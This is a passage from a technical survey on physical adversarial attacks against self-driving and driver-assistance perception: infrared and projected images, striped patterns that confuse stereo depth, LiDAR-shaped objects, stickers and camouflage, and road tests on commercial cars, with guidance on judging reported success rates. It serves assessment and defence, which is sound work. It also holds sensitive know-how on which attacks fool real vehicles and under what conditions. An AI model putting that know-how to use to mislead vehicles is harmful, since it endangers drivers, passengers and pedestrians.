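Open daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so this equipment seems to be a threat mainly at night, at dusk, under heavy cloud or in deep shade. A stronger lamp would work in brighter light. Headlights made no significant difference in the tests, so a car's own lights are unlikely to protect it.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 networks at distances of up to 20 metres, using a spinning row of infrared lights that draws a picture in the air, as some advertising displays do. At five metres, a 30-centimetre display fooled the classifier every time with a stop sign but only 16.7% of the time with a 30 km/h speed limit. The paper says an attacker can change the picture and trigger it remotely. This would let them target a single car, and an investigator might find an untouched sign afterwards.

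Projectors can do something similar with visible light. The 2022 survey describes one such attack, called SLAP, whose alterations disappear when the projector is turned off. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the projector has to be so bright that people can notice it.

### Stripes that confuse depth estimates

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

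distance = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. A shift of 30 pixels between the two images then means the object is 10 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in one image also matches its neighbours in the other. Shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit almost as well, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres. The car may brake too late if the software chooses 15 metres, or for no reason if it chooses 7.5.

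Small patches need a more elaborate structure than a simple repeated pattern. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with such a pattern hardly affected a depth network, which estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres when it was 7. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a texture that blends it into the background from many viewpoints. The textures made a complete driving program miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

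The most recent work used a real vehicle. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem close enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi notes that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. These cases may matter more to an assessor because cars encounter such structures far more often than attackers. The announcement does not say how often the attack worked or from what distance, so it shows that the error is possible but not how likely it is.

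Measuring these errors requires a reliable reference distance. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests in which researchers drove a small ground vehicle towards patches until it was two metres away, collecting about 144 pairs of images in each test. The vehicle had no separate depth sensor, so the researchers had to compare the attacked network's distances with other estimates from camera images. A laser scanner or a tape measure would have given a more reliable reference.

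### Objects shaped to mislead LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses, so ordinary printed patterns and shadows affect it much less than they affect a camera. An attacker can instead look for a shape whose reflections cause a network to miss the object or mistake it for something else. The search can use the same averaging method, with the object's shape replacing the printed pattern and *T* covering the car's position and the places where the beams land.

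Distance limits how much detail such a shape can use. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 3.5 centimetres apart on an object 10 metres away and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. At 50 metres, an object half a metre wide would return only about three points across, so the network would hardly detect its finer features. The object also has to be solid and fairly large, so it is harder to put up than a sticker, though it might pass for roadside rubbish or a load on a roof.

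An assessor cannot assume that the success rate from a camera test applies to LiDAR. A successful LiDAR attack also does not show that the object would fool a camera recording it at the same moment.

### Comparing the measured attacks

The table compares four of the camera attacks described above. The success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks because they come from different networks and definitions of success.

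| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Distance tested | What a passer-by sees | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster or stickers that hide a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | The sign itself | Up to 9 metres | A faded or vandalised sign | 63.5% to 72.5% of outdoor frames |
| Picture that a network takes for a sign (Ma and colleagues) | Any surface in view of the road | Several distances | A logo or graffiti | 83.3% of trials on average |
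| Infrared projection (Zimmer and colleagues) | A spot about 2 metres from the sign | 4 to 9 metres standing; from 30 metres moving | A normal sign, and a small device if it is not hidden | 79.8% to 99.4% of frames when moving |
| Spinning infrared display (Kühr and colleagues) | A position close to the sign | Up to 20 metres | No visible picture, but possibly the device | 100% or 16.7% at 5 metres, depending on the sign |

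All of these rates measure attacks on the perception component alone. Wang and colleagues found in simulation that even attacks that often fool a detector may fail to make a car run a stop sign.

### How a test can mislead

A weak attack can make a network look safe, as in Lu and colleagues' first experiment. Researchers who present a new attack also have little reason to make older ones work as well as possible. Zimmer and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier infrared methods, but one was a wearable design for fooling thermal cameras, which they had to adapt to road signs. They could not include two others in the comparison because the code was unavailable. If a manufacturer tests its detector with a poorly adapted copy of a published attack, the detector may pass only because the copy is weak.

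Testing an attack on a small network can overstate how well it works. Eykholt and colleagues' first classifier worked on images 32 pixels square, and Zimmer and colleagues used the same small design for American signs in their digital tests nine years later. The design is convenient for comparing attacks, but an attack that fools it may fail against a modern detector trained on millions of road scenes.

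Attacks also work best against the network they were designed on. The stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO in 63.5% of outdoor frames hid it from Faster R-CNN in 18.9%. Chen and colleagues tried one of their patterns, which aimed for any wrong label, on seven other detectors, and each still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 photographs. A tester who reports only the first network's result overstates the risk from an outsider who cannot obtain the car's software. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed a patch on two detectors at once so that it would work better on others. They report detailed digital results, but for the physical tests they show pictures and claim high success without giving a rate.

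Some of a patch's effect comes from covering part of the object. Zhu and colleagues checked this in their digital tests by also using plain patches, which lets a reader tell how much of the drop in score came from the adversarial pattern. On one set of images, three detectors averaged a score of 54.2 out of 100 with a grey patch and 28.3 with the adversarial one.

The same attack can succeed or fail depending on the detection threshold. Chen and colleagues counted a detection whenever the network was at least 30% confident, while Eykholt and colleagues' copy of Faster R-CNN required 80%. A sign that the network identified with 60% confidence would count as detected in the first test but hidden in the second.

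Averages over video frames depend on how fast the tester drives. At 24 frames a second, Chen and colleagues' camera took about 11 frames per metre at 5 mph but fewer than four at 15 mph. If the driver slows down near the sign, the final metres count most in the average, although a car at normal speed could no longer stop in time from there.

Neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical, so they also don't count as separate trials. A hundred frames from a single approach show how one pattern performed on one day. Even when trials are separate, a run of successes can leave the true success rate uncertain. Zimmer and colleagues found that ten patterns out of ten worked, but the true rate could have been much lower, since an attack that works 74% of the time would succeed in all ten trials in about one in 20 such tests.

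### What a test report must state

A reader who has to judge the risk to a particular vehicle needs the following:

- what the attacker knew about the network, how many queries the attack took, and what the attacker had to touch or place near the road;
- which network the tester used, its training data, its detection threshold and whether the vehicle runs the same version;
- the distances, angles and light levels for which the tester designed the attack, and those at which the tester measured it, including the conditions where it failed;
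- the success rate in each band of distance, not only the average, with the stopping distance at the vehicle's normal speed marked;
- the longest run of consecutive frames in which the attack worked, because a tracker can bridge short gaps;
- results for an unaltered object and for a plain patch of the same size, from the same positions;
- the number of separate patterns, drives and days;
- the success rate on at least one network that played no part in designing the attack.

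A hypothetical result in this form might read: "At 800 lux, the detector first found the altered sign less than 15 metres away in 18 of 20 drives at 30 mph. It found the unaltered sign more than 40 metres away in all 20." The attack could fool the detector in the same average share of frames in a test where the detector found the altered sign at 40 metres and lost it again at 10.

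## Testing whether the whole vehicle fails

An attack that hides a stop sign matters only if the car then crosses the stop line. To check this, a tester has to run the whole driving program in a closed loop, where its decisions control a real or simulated car and affect the next camera image. In an open-loop test, the tester replays a recorded drive, so the next image is the same whatever the software decides. Closing the loop can make an attack either less or more effective. A car that slows down has more frames in which to correct an error, while the camera on a car that starts to drift records an increasingly unfamiliar view of the road.

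The tester then counts unsafe events, such as crossing the stop line, hitting a person or braking harder than a stated limit. A combined score can hide these events. Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public ranking of driving programs. *AD²* (2026) gives the ranking's formula, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway.

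### Stop-sign attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues measured component-level and system-level success for the same attacks. They tested three published methods of hiding stop signs against Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO, in five combinations of method and detector. They could not get the original code, so they rebuilt two of the methods and used images supplied by the inventors of the third.

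The researchers printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres away. They divided this approach into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per band.

A driving simulator then used these measured rates. Whenever the simulated car had the sign in view, the software randomly kept or dropped the detection at the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the driving program was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. For each attack, the car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

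At speeds where the car obeyed an unaltered sign, none of the published attacks made it cross the line. Their component-level success rates ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, and the highest figure looks much weaker when broken down by distance. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLO v2, the target of that attack, found the sign. The last column is for a redesigned attack, described below.

| Distance from the sign | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
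|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 metres | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 5–10 metres | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
| 10–15 metres | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15–20 metres | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 20–45 metres | 0% | 0.1% or less | 0% |

The 71.2% is an average over all nine distance bands, five of which lie beyond 20 metres, where the detector also missed the unaltered sign. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign over the same bands was 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake, the original attack did not make the detector miss the sign any more often.

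### How many frames an attack has to win

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*).

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. The attack therefore works only if the tracker has no record of the sign when the car is 15 metres from the stop line. Any delay in the software or the brakes moves that point further from the line.

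The tracker creates a track after *H* detections in a row and deletes it after *R* misses in a row. Wang and colleagues give *H* = 4 for Apollo, 3 for Autoware and 4 for a tracker from a research paper. The table below lists *R* for each.

Under one of the attacks on YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, compared with 100% for an unaltered sign. The attack therefore had a 9.6% chance of succeeding in each frame. At 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.67 metres between frames, so it captures about seven in that range. Under Apollo's rule, the attack must succeed in six frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is 0.096 to the power of 6, or less than one in a million.

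| Tracker | Misses in a row needed to delete a track | Distance the car covers meanwhile | Chance at a 9.6% miss rate | Miss rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 5 | 3.4 metres | 1 in 120,000 | 87% |
| Apollo | 6 | 4 metres | 1 in 1.3 million | 89% |
| Research tracker | 40 | 27 metres | Less than 1 in 10 million | 98% |

Alternatively, the attack can prevent the tracker from creating a track. To do this under Apollo's rule, it must stop the detector from ever finding the sign four times in a row. The attack worked better further away, and between 20 and 25 metres the detector found the sign in only 38.2% of frames. But at a detection rate of 90.4% in the last seven frames before the braking point, the chance of four detections in a row is about 86%, so the car would usually notice the sign just in time.

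Real misses tend to cluster, but these calculations treat each frame as independent, as did the simulation when it dropped detections at random. Suppose that glare makes the detector miss the sign in every frame from 20 to 15 metres on one approach in ten, and that it never misses on the other nine. The average detection rate is 90%, almost the same as before, but the car could run the sign on one approach in ten instead of one in a million.

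With only ten runs per combination, a result of no violations also leaves the true rate uncertain.

### Redesigning the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks. The first concerned the apparent size of the sign. Designers had used expectation over transformation with every size equally likely, but a camera on an approaching car takes many more pictures of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears

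*s* = *f* × *L* / *D*

pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at a constant speed *v* and the camera takes η images a second, the number of images per pixel of apparent width is

η × *f* × *L* / (*v* × *s*²).

The camera therefore takes four times as many images with the object about 50 pixels wide as with it about 100 pixels wide. The redesigned search samples object sizes in the same proportions.

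The second change limited the search to distances that affect the outcome. The shortest is the car's stopping distance, because detecting the sign any later cannot prevent a violation. The longest is the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign.

The first change alone raised the average violation rate from zero to 20%, and the second alone to 28%. Together they raised it by about 70 percentage points. The average leaves out speeds at which the car also ran the unaltered sign. At 25 mph, the car needs about 10 metres to stop, and the redesigned attack on YOLO v2 cut the sign's detection rate at distances of 10 to 15 metres from 76.2% to 12.0%. The car ran the sign in all ten trials.

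The attack on YOLO v5 worked in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment. A slower car can brake later, when it is closer to the sign and the attack is weaker.

The braking rate matters as much as the pattern. When braking at a gentler 3.4 m/s², a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. At that rate, the original YOLO v5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, compared with none at 6 m/s². The finding that published attacks caused no violations therefore holds only for a car that brakes hard. An assessor should use the braking rate that the car's software commands, and repeat the calculation for a wet road.

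The finding also does not extend to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, inserting the pattern digitally into real video. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. They did not test an ordinary T-shirt, so some of the collisions might have happened without either pattern.

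All of these attacks assumed white-box access to the detector. Wang and colleagues did not test any commercial cars or any defences, such as checking a camera's pedestrian detections against LiDAR. Some commercial cars store a sign in memory after detecting it, which makes the sign harder to hide.

### When other software overrules the network

The stop-sign attacks had to get past a tracker, but an attack on the network that plans the car's path faces different obstacles, which Wong and colleagues studied in CARLA. They attacked three driving programs from the public ranking, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. The attacker knew the parameters of the network that processes the camera images but could not alter the GPS signal or any other part of the program. When no patch was present, all three drove through the two test locations without a fault.

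A patch on a straight road made each car stop. For TCP, Wong and colleagues repeated the test three times with the same result. A patch of random noise had no effect, nor did one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. However, they counted unfinished routes, and stopping endangers people mainly if another vehicle is close behind.

The steering patches failed because other software corrected the network's output. To test this protection further, Wong and colleagues set the aim of TCP's network to a constant left turn without using a patch, which gave them more control than any patch could. The car still stayed in its lane because TCP fell back on the GPS route.

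With this rule switched off, the patch steered TCP out of its lane. Even with its own rules off, NEAT still resisted a patch, probably because of its PID controller, which calculates steering from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Wong and colleagues estimate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

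They give no steering results for Rails. This is unfortunate because Rails uses no GPS route points and its network issues driving commands directly, so it lacks what protected TCP.

An earlier attack on a system that follows lane lines was much more successful. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed road patches that look like dirt to mislead automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a driver supervises. They targeted OpenPilot, whose public code lets an attacker study the network. The patches succeeded more than 97.5% of the time in under a second, according to the project slides *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*. That leaves a supervising driver almost no time to react.

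In simulated driving scenarios, the patches caused a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. Lane centring gets its path from the lane markings, so it has no separate route to check a false lane against. Emergency braking is designed mainly for obstacles ahead, so it may help little when the car swerves.

### Steering a car to another destination

A patch on the road influences a car for only a few seconds. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put a screen on the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim. They prepared five patterns meant to make the victim steer 18 or 6 degrees left, straight ahead, or 6 or 18 degrees right. A rear camera measures how far the victim is from the attacker's chosen route, and the software shows whichever pattern should bring the victim closer to that route. This feedback lets the attacker correct for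 a pattern that works badly.

In CARLA, the attack brought the victim vehicle to within six metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It worked with two driving programs, TCP and SimLingo. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. The vehicle mostly drove normally and ran no red lights, although it failed to make a second stop at two of five stop signs. The danger to a passenger would be ending up somewhere the attacker chose, rather than a crash.

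The main attack assumes that the attacker has the victim's network or one that behaves similarly, but cannot see the victim's outputs or planned route during the drive. To test an attacker with less access, Sun and colleagues designed patterns on one version of TCP and used them against two others on four routes. The victims followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. This suggests that the attack may still work after a software update, but it is weak evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar car, because every version tested belonged to the same family.

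Wong and colleagues had found TCP hard to steer, so the two results seem to conflict. The moving screen may explain the difference because, unlike a fixed patch, it can correct the victim's course repeatedly. The two teams may also have tested different versions of TCP, since Sun and colleagues describe its PID controller but no GPS rule. Their main results include no runs with the lead car's screen blank, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the victim following that car. An assessor would need to repeat the attack with the GPS rule on and off and with the screen blank.

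### Attacks on planners that score possible paths

Some newer driving programs use one large network to turn camera images into a planned path. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths and choose the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores 0.61 and one that hits the car ahead scores 0.59, a small change to the image may reverse their order. None of the four planners checks the chosen path for safety afterwards.

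The attack used white-box access in two ways. In the first, the attacker altered each front-camera image separately, changing pixels by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Collision rates rose from 1–11% to 26–51%, depending on the planner. This attacker must first break into the car's camera feed, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

The second attacker used one fixed patch, pasted into the images so that it covered half the outline of another vehicle. Across all the recorded drives, the patch raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%. The rates of the other three planners rose by about one to seven percentage points. These figures are more relevant to a roadside attacker, though Bouzidi and colleagues did not print the patch.

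Their results also show why a tester should count collisions. On one recorded drive, a patch of random colours had a 100% "attack success rate" against a planner, but the planner's collision rate stayed at 16.7%.

Even those collision rates come from an open-loop benchmark, in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that such scores can be misleading. Training the DiffusionDrive planner on one set of adversarial scenes gave it the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test the retrained planner collided in 38.8% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the original. An open-loop result can therefore identify a weakness worth testing, but the size of the effect may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

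Researchers can check a replayed attack by repeating it in a closed loop, as *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) did for cars that share sensor data. The attacker sends false data as a participant in the sharing, so the attack needs access to the network but no pattern on the road. In CARLA, the false data made the victim brake without reason on 9 of 12 roads, slowing it by an average of 11.7 km/h. It also delayed braking for a stopped vehicle in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the victim was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

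### Camouflage on another vehicle

Paint or film on a car can also deceive the cars around it. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern that looks different from each angle as the victim car passes. This makes the victim's detector place the camouflaged car slightly further to one side in each frame, on average 0.12, 0.29 and then 0.52 metres from its true position. The tracker treats this as movement, and the planner brakes for a car that seems to be cutting in. Jia and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in trackers by shifting bounding boxes in recorded video.

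Ju and colleagues counted a test as a success if the vehicle braked at 3 m/s² or more. On scenes they had not used to design the pattern being tested, the success rate was 55% with one set of tracking and planning software and 62% with another. The highest rate, 87.5%, came from only eight scenes, which they had also used to design the pattern.

The researchers had white-box access to the detector. A pattern designed on one detector transferred poorly to another, moving the car's apparent position by at most 0.13 metres. The researchers also selected scenes in which the other car was close to the victim's path and the viewing angle changed enough. The success rates therefore come from favourable moments in recorded drives, with the camouflage added by computer, and are not an estimate of how often a passing car would brake.

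In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stuck a printed pattern on a full-size Audi to hide it from networks that combine images from several cameras into a top-down map. They designed the pattern with white-box access to one such network and tested it on three others. On average, those three missed the camouflaged car in 51% of the cases in which they had detected it in its normal paint.

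Lyu and colleagues obtained stronger evidence of transfer than Ju and colleagues, but they measured only detection. If a network missed the Audi in 51% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of six misses in a row would be about 2%. The true chance could be far higher from a bad angle. Measuring it would take continuous video of a car approaching the Audi, followed by a closed-loop test at speeds where a late detection leaves too little room to stop.

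### What simulators and small test cars leave out

A simulator lets a tester repeat a dangerous approach hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. This is how Wong and colleagues showed that a GPS rule, not the network, kept TCP in its lane. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from their simulator closely matched those from the same tests in the real world. But a simulation includes only the effects that someone has programmed into it.

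Simulations often fail to reproduce real lighting. Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on their patches because CARLA's daylight bleached the colours, so the simulation didn't test the patches in sunlight or shadow. Sun and colleagues included weather in their simulation, and the attack failed in 3 of 14 conditions, twice in heavy rain and once when a low sun reflected off the lead car. Those failures indicate which conditions to test outdoors, but not how much rain would stop a real attack. Wang and colleagues partly avoided the problem by filming real signs and simulating only the driving.

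A simulator can also hide the danger of a slow response. In *AD²*'s tests, the simulator moves forward in steps of a twentieth of a second and waits for the driving program to answer before each step. If the program takes half a second to respond, the simulated car does not move in the meantime, whereas a real car at 30 mph would travel almost seven metres.

Tests on small cars have shown such delays. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on two inexpensive test cars whose computers have about 33 milliseconds to process each image. In one attack, an attacker already inside the car's software recalculated the pixel changes in several steps for every image. This attack disturbed the steering, slowed the computer and lowered the frame rate. They also projected false lane lines onto the track, which requires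 no access to the software, and these changed the steering without slowing the computer.

Sun and colleagues also tested their patterns through a real camera, using two model cars indoors. They put a phone showing the patterns on the back of one car and had the other follow it. The pattern for a left turn changed the follower's steering to an average of 20.5 degrees left, and the one for a right turn changed it to an average of 13.1 degrees right. But the follower's only instruction was to go straight, so the test did not show that the patterns could overcome a planned route, traffic or a GPS check.

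Speed is the hardest thing to reproduce at small scale, so a collision rate from a model track cannot be scaled up to a road. Nguyen and colleagues' cars travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second and relied on a single camera, with no other sensors to check it against. Braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 2 metres per second stops in 33 centimetres, while one at 30 mph needs 15 metres. If each loses sight of an obstacle for half a second, the small car travels one metre in that time and the full-size car nearly seven.

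Neither method can replace a manufacturer's software if the tester doesn't have it. An assessor can use simulation to find the combinations of speed, distance and braking in which an attack comes closest to causing a crash. The assessor can then repeat those cases on a closed track with the full-size car, its own sensors and unmodified software, using a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian.

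## Testing cars already on sale

Testers can buy or rent a car to test the manufacturer's unmodified software. The network inside is usually secret, so they have to judge an attack by what the dashboard shows and how the car moves. The cars in the tests below have driver-assistance systems, which read signs, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible.

### Demonstrations on single cars, 2019 to 2020

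Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the lane-keeping function of a Tesla Model S's Autopilot. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it altered images and read the output of its neural network. They first tried to stop the network from detecting a lane line. On a real road, this took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected the attack was difficult because Tesla had trained the network on many worn and partly covered lines.

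Creating a false line was much easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car detected them as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them across the junction into the oncoming lane. An attacker could do this without breaking into the victim's car. The lab found that the car had steered by lane recognition alone, and argued that it could have avoided the error by recognising that the false line led into oncoming traffic.

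According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. That answer depends on an attentive driver and would not cover a car with nobody at the wheel. Tesla had already fixed the main software flaw behind the break-in, but it mentioned no change to lane recognition in its reply. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised the lab's work.

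In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee designed stickers for speed-limit signs using their own classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, until only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The tape alone still worked, so an attacker would not have needed a computed pattern.

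The misread sign affected the car's speed because a feature sets the cruise control to the posted limit. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch on cruise control, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review reported that both Teslas sped up by 50 mph, but McAfee says its testers braked well before the car reached the target speed. The effect seemed to occur only the first time the driver switched on cruise control. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Fortune (2020) that a real attack was "quite improbable" until cars are truly autonomous.

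Mobileye responded that the altered sign could also fool a person, and that the company had not designed the camera for autonomous driving. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem on that generation of hardware. Owners of those cars could not upgrade to the newer hardware. Mobileye's newest camera, in a 2020 car, did not seem to be fooled, though McAfee called its testing very limited. By then, Tesla had stopped installing Mobileye cameras, and its newest models did not appear to read speed-limit signs at all.

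In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected ordinary pictures of people, cars and signs, or showed them on a screen. A Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when an advertisement on a screen showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds. A Mobileye 630, a driver-alert system, gave false notifications.

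The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid pedestrian to detect. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose, as a precaution, to have the car act on the camera's detection even when the other sensors found nothing. If so, an assessor who counts radar as a barrier against hiding attacks cannot assume it also protects against appearing attacks.

Neither company accepted that the pictures exposed a security flaw. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye told the researchers that its system had detected an image of a street sign and was right to accept it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature for some of the tests. The researchers replied that the feature had played no part when the car braked for the pedestrian or followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic.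 Tesla later removed the experimental code. A Tesla with newer hardware still stopped for the sign in the advertisement.

### Thirty combinations on four popular cars

These demonstrations showed that particular cars could be fooled, but each covered only one or two makes, which the researchers had chosen themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often published attacks work on popular cars. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. Ningfei Wang, the first author, had also led the 2023 simulations in which published stop-sign attacks fooled a detector but not the car.

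The team borrowed or rented four of the following five models, from the 2023 and 2024 model years: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers called the cars C1 to C4 and did not reveal which four models they had tested.

The researchers tested hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both, making five car-sign pairs. On each pair, they tried three published attacks: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They designed one version of each attack on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN, both research networks, without knowledge of the cars' own networks. This gave 30 combinations.

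None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. In the original papers' settings, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in those papers. Mistakes in rebuilding the attacks therefore probably don't explain failures on the cars.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, the fastest speed allowed there. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed-limit sign. The researchers tested each combination three times. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

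| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign in all three runs | Combinations that never hid it | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 | 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 | 6 | Yes |

Two combinations always worked and 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar networks. The older figure is a component-level rate and the new one depends on what the car displayed, so they do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a high transfer rate between research networks is poor evidence that an attack will work on a car.

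The older transfer rates did not predict which attack would succeed. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported fooling one unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but they hid the stop sign from C2 every time when designed on Faster R-CNN. SIB also hid it from C2 every time when designed on YOLO v5.

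The 6.67% is an average over cars and attacks, so it does not give the risk to any one car. An attacker who wanted to fool C2 could rent one, try the six stop-sign combinations and keep one that worked. The researchers needed a little over two hours per car for all their runs, so this search would fit into an afternoon. Owners of the five models cannot tell from the paper whether their car is C2. Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about the results, but the paper reports no replies or fixes.

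### How three of the cars remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. Even after a minute, C2, C3 and C4 still reacted as if the sign were there, while C1 did not react in any of the tests.

An ordinary tracker stops tracking an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. These three cars instead stored the sign's type and location until they had passed that location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once a car has stored a sign, a hiding attack has no effect. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because the car has to detect the false sign only once.

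Suppose that a car has *m* separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign. A hiding attack that wins each moment with probability *h* has to win them all, while an appearing attack that wins each with probability *a* needs only one. If the moments are independent, their chances of success are

hiding: *h*<sup>*m*</sup>  appearing: 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*m*</sup>

A hiding attack must work at every moment, so one that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments succeeds overall with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. An appearing attack needs to work at only one moment, so one that works 10% of the time at each succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. The hiding attack would score nine times as high in a component-level test, but the appearing attack is almost twice as likely to change what the car displays.

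The number of moments depends on the distance *d* at which the car can first detect the sign, its speed *v* and the time *t* it needs to store a detection:

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows *t*. The cars stored signs shown for one second, the shortest time tested, so *t* is at most about a second and could be as short as a single camera frame. The table shows how much the value of *t* matters for a sign that the car can detect from 30 metres away.

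| Speed | Time needed to store a sign | Moments | Hiding attack that wins 90% of moments | Appearing attack that wins 10% of moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1 second | 2.2 | 79% | 21% |
| 30 mph | 0.05 seconds | 45 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 mph | 1 second | 13 | 24% | 76% |

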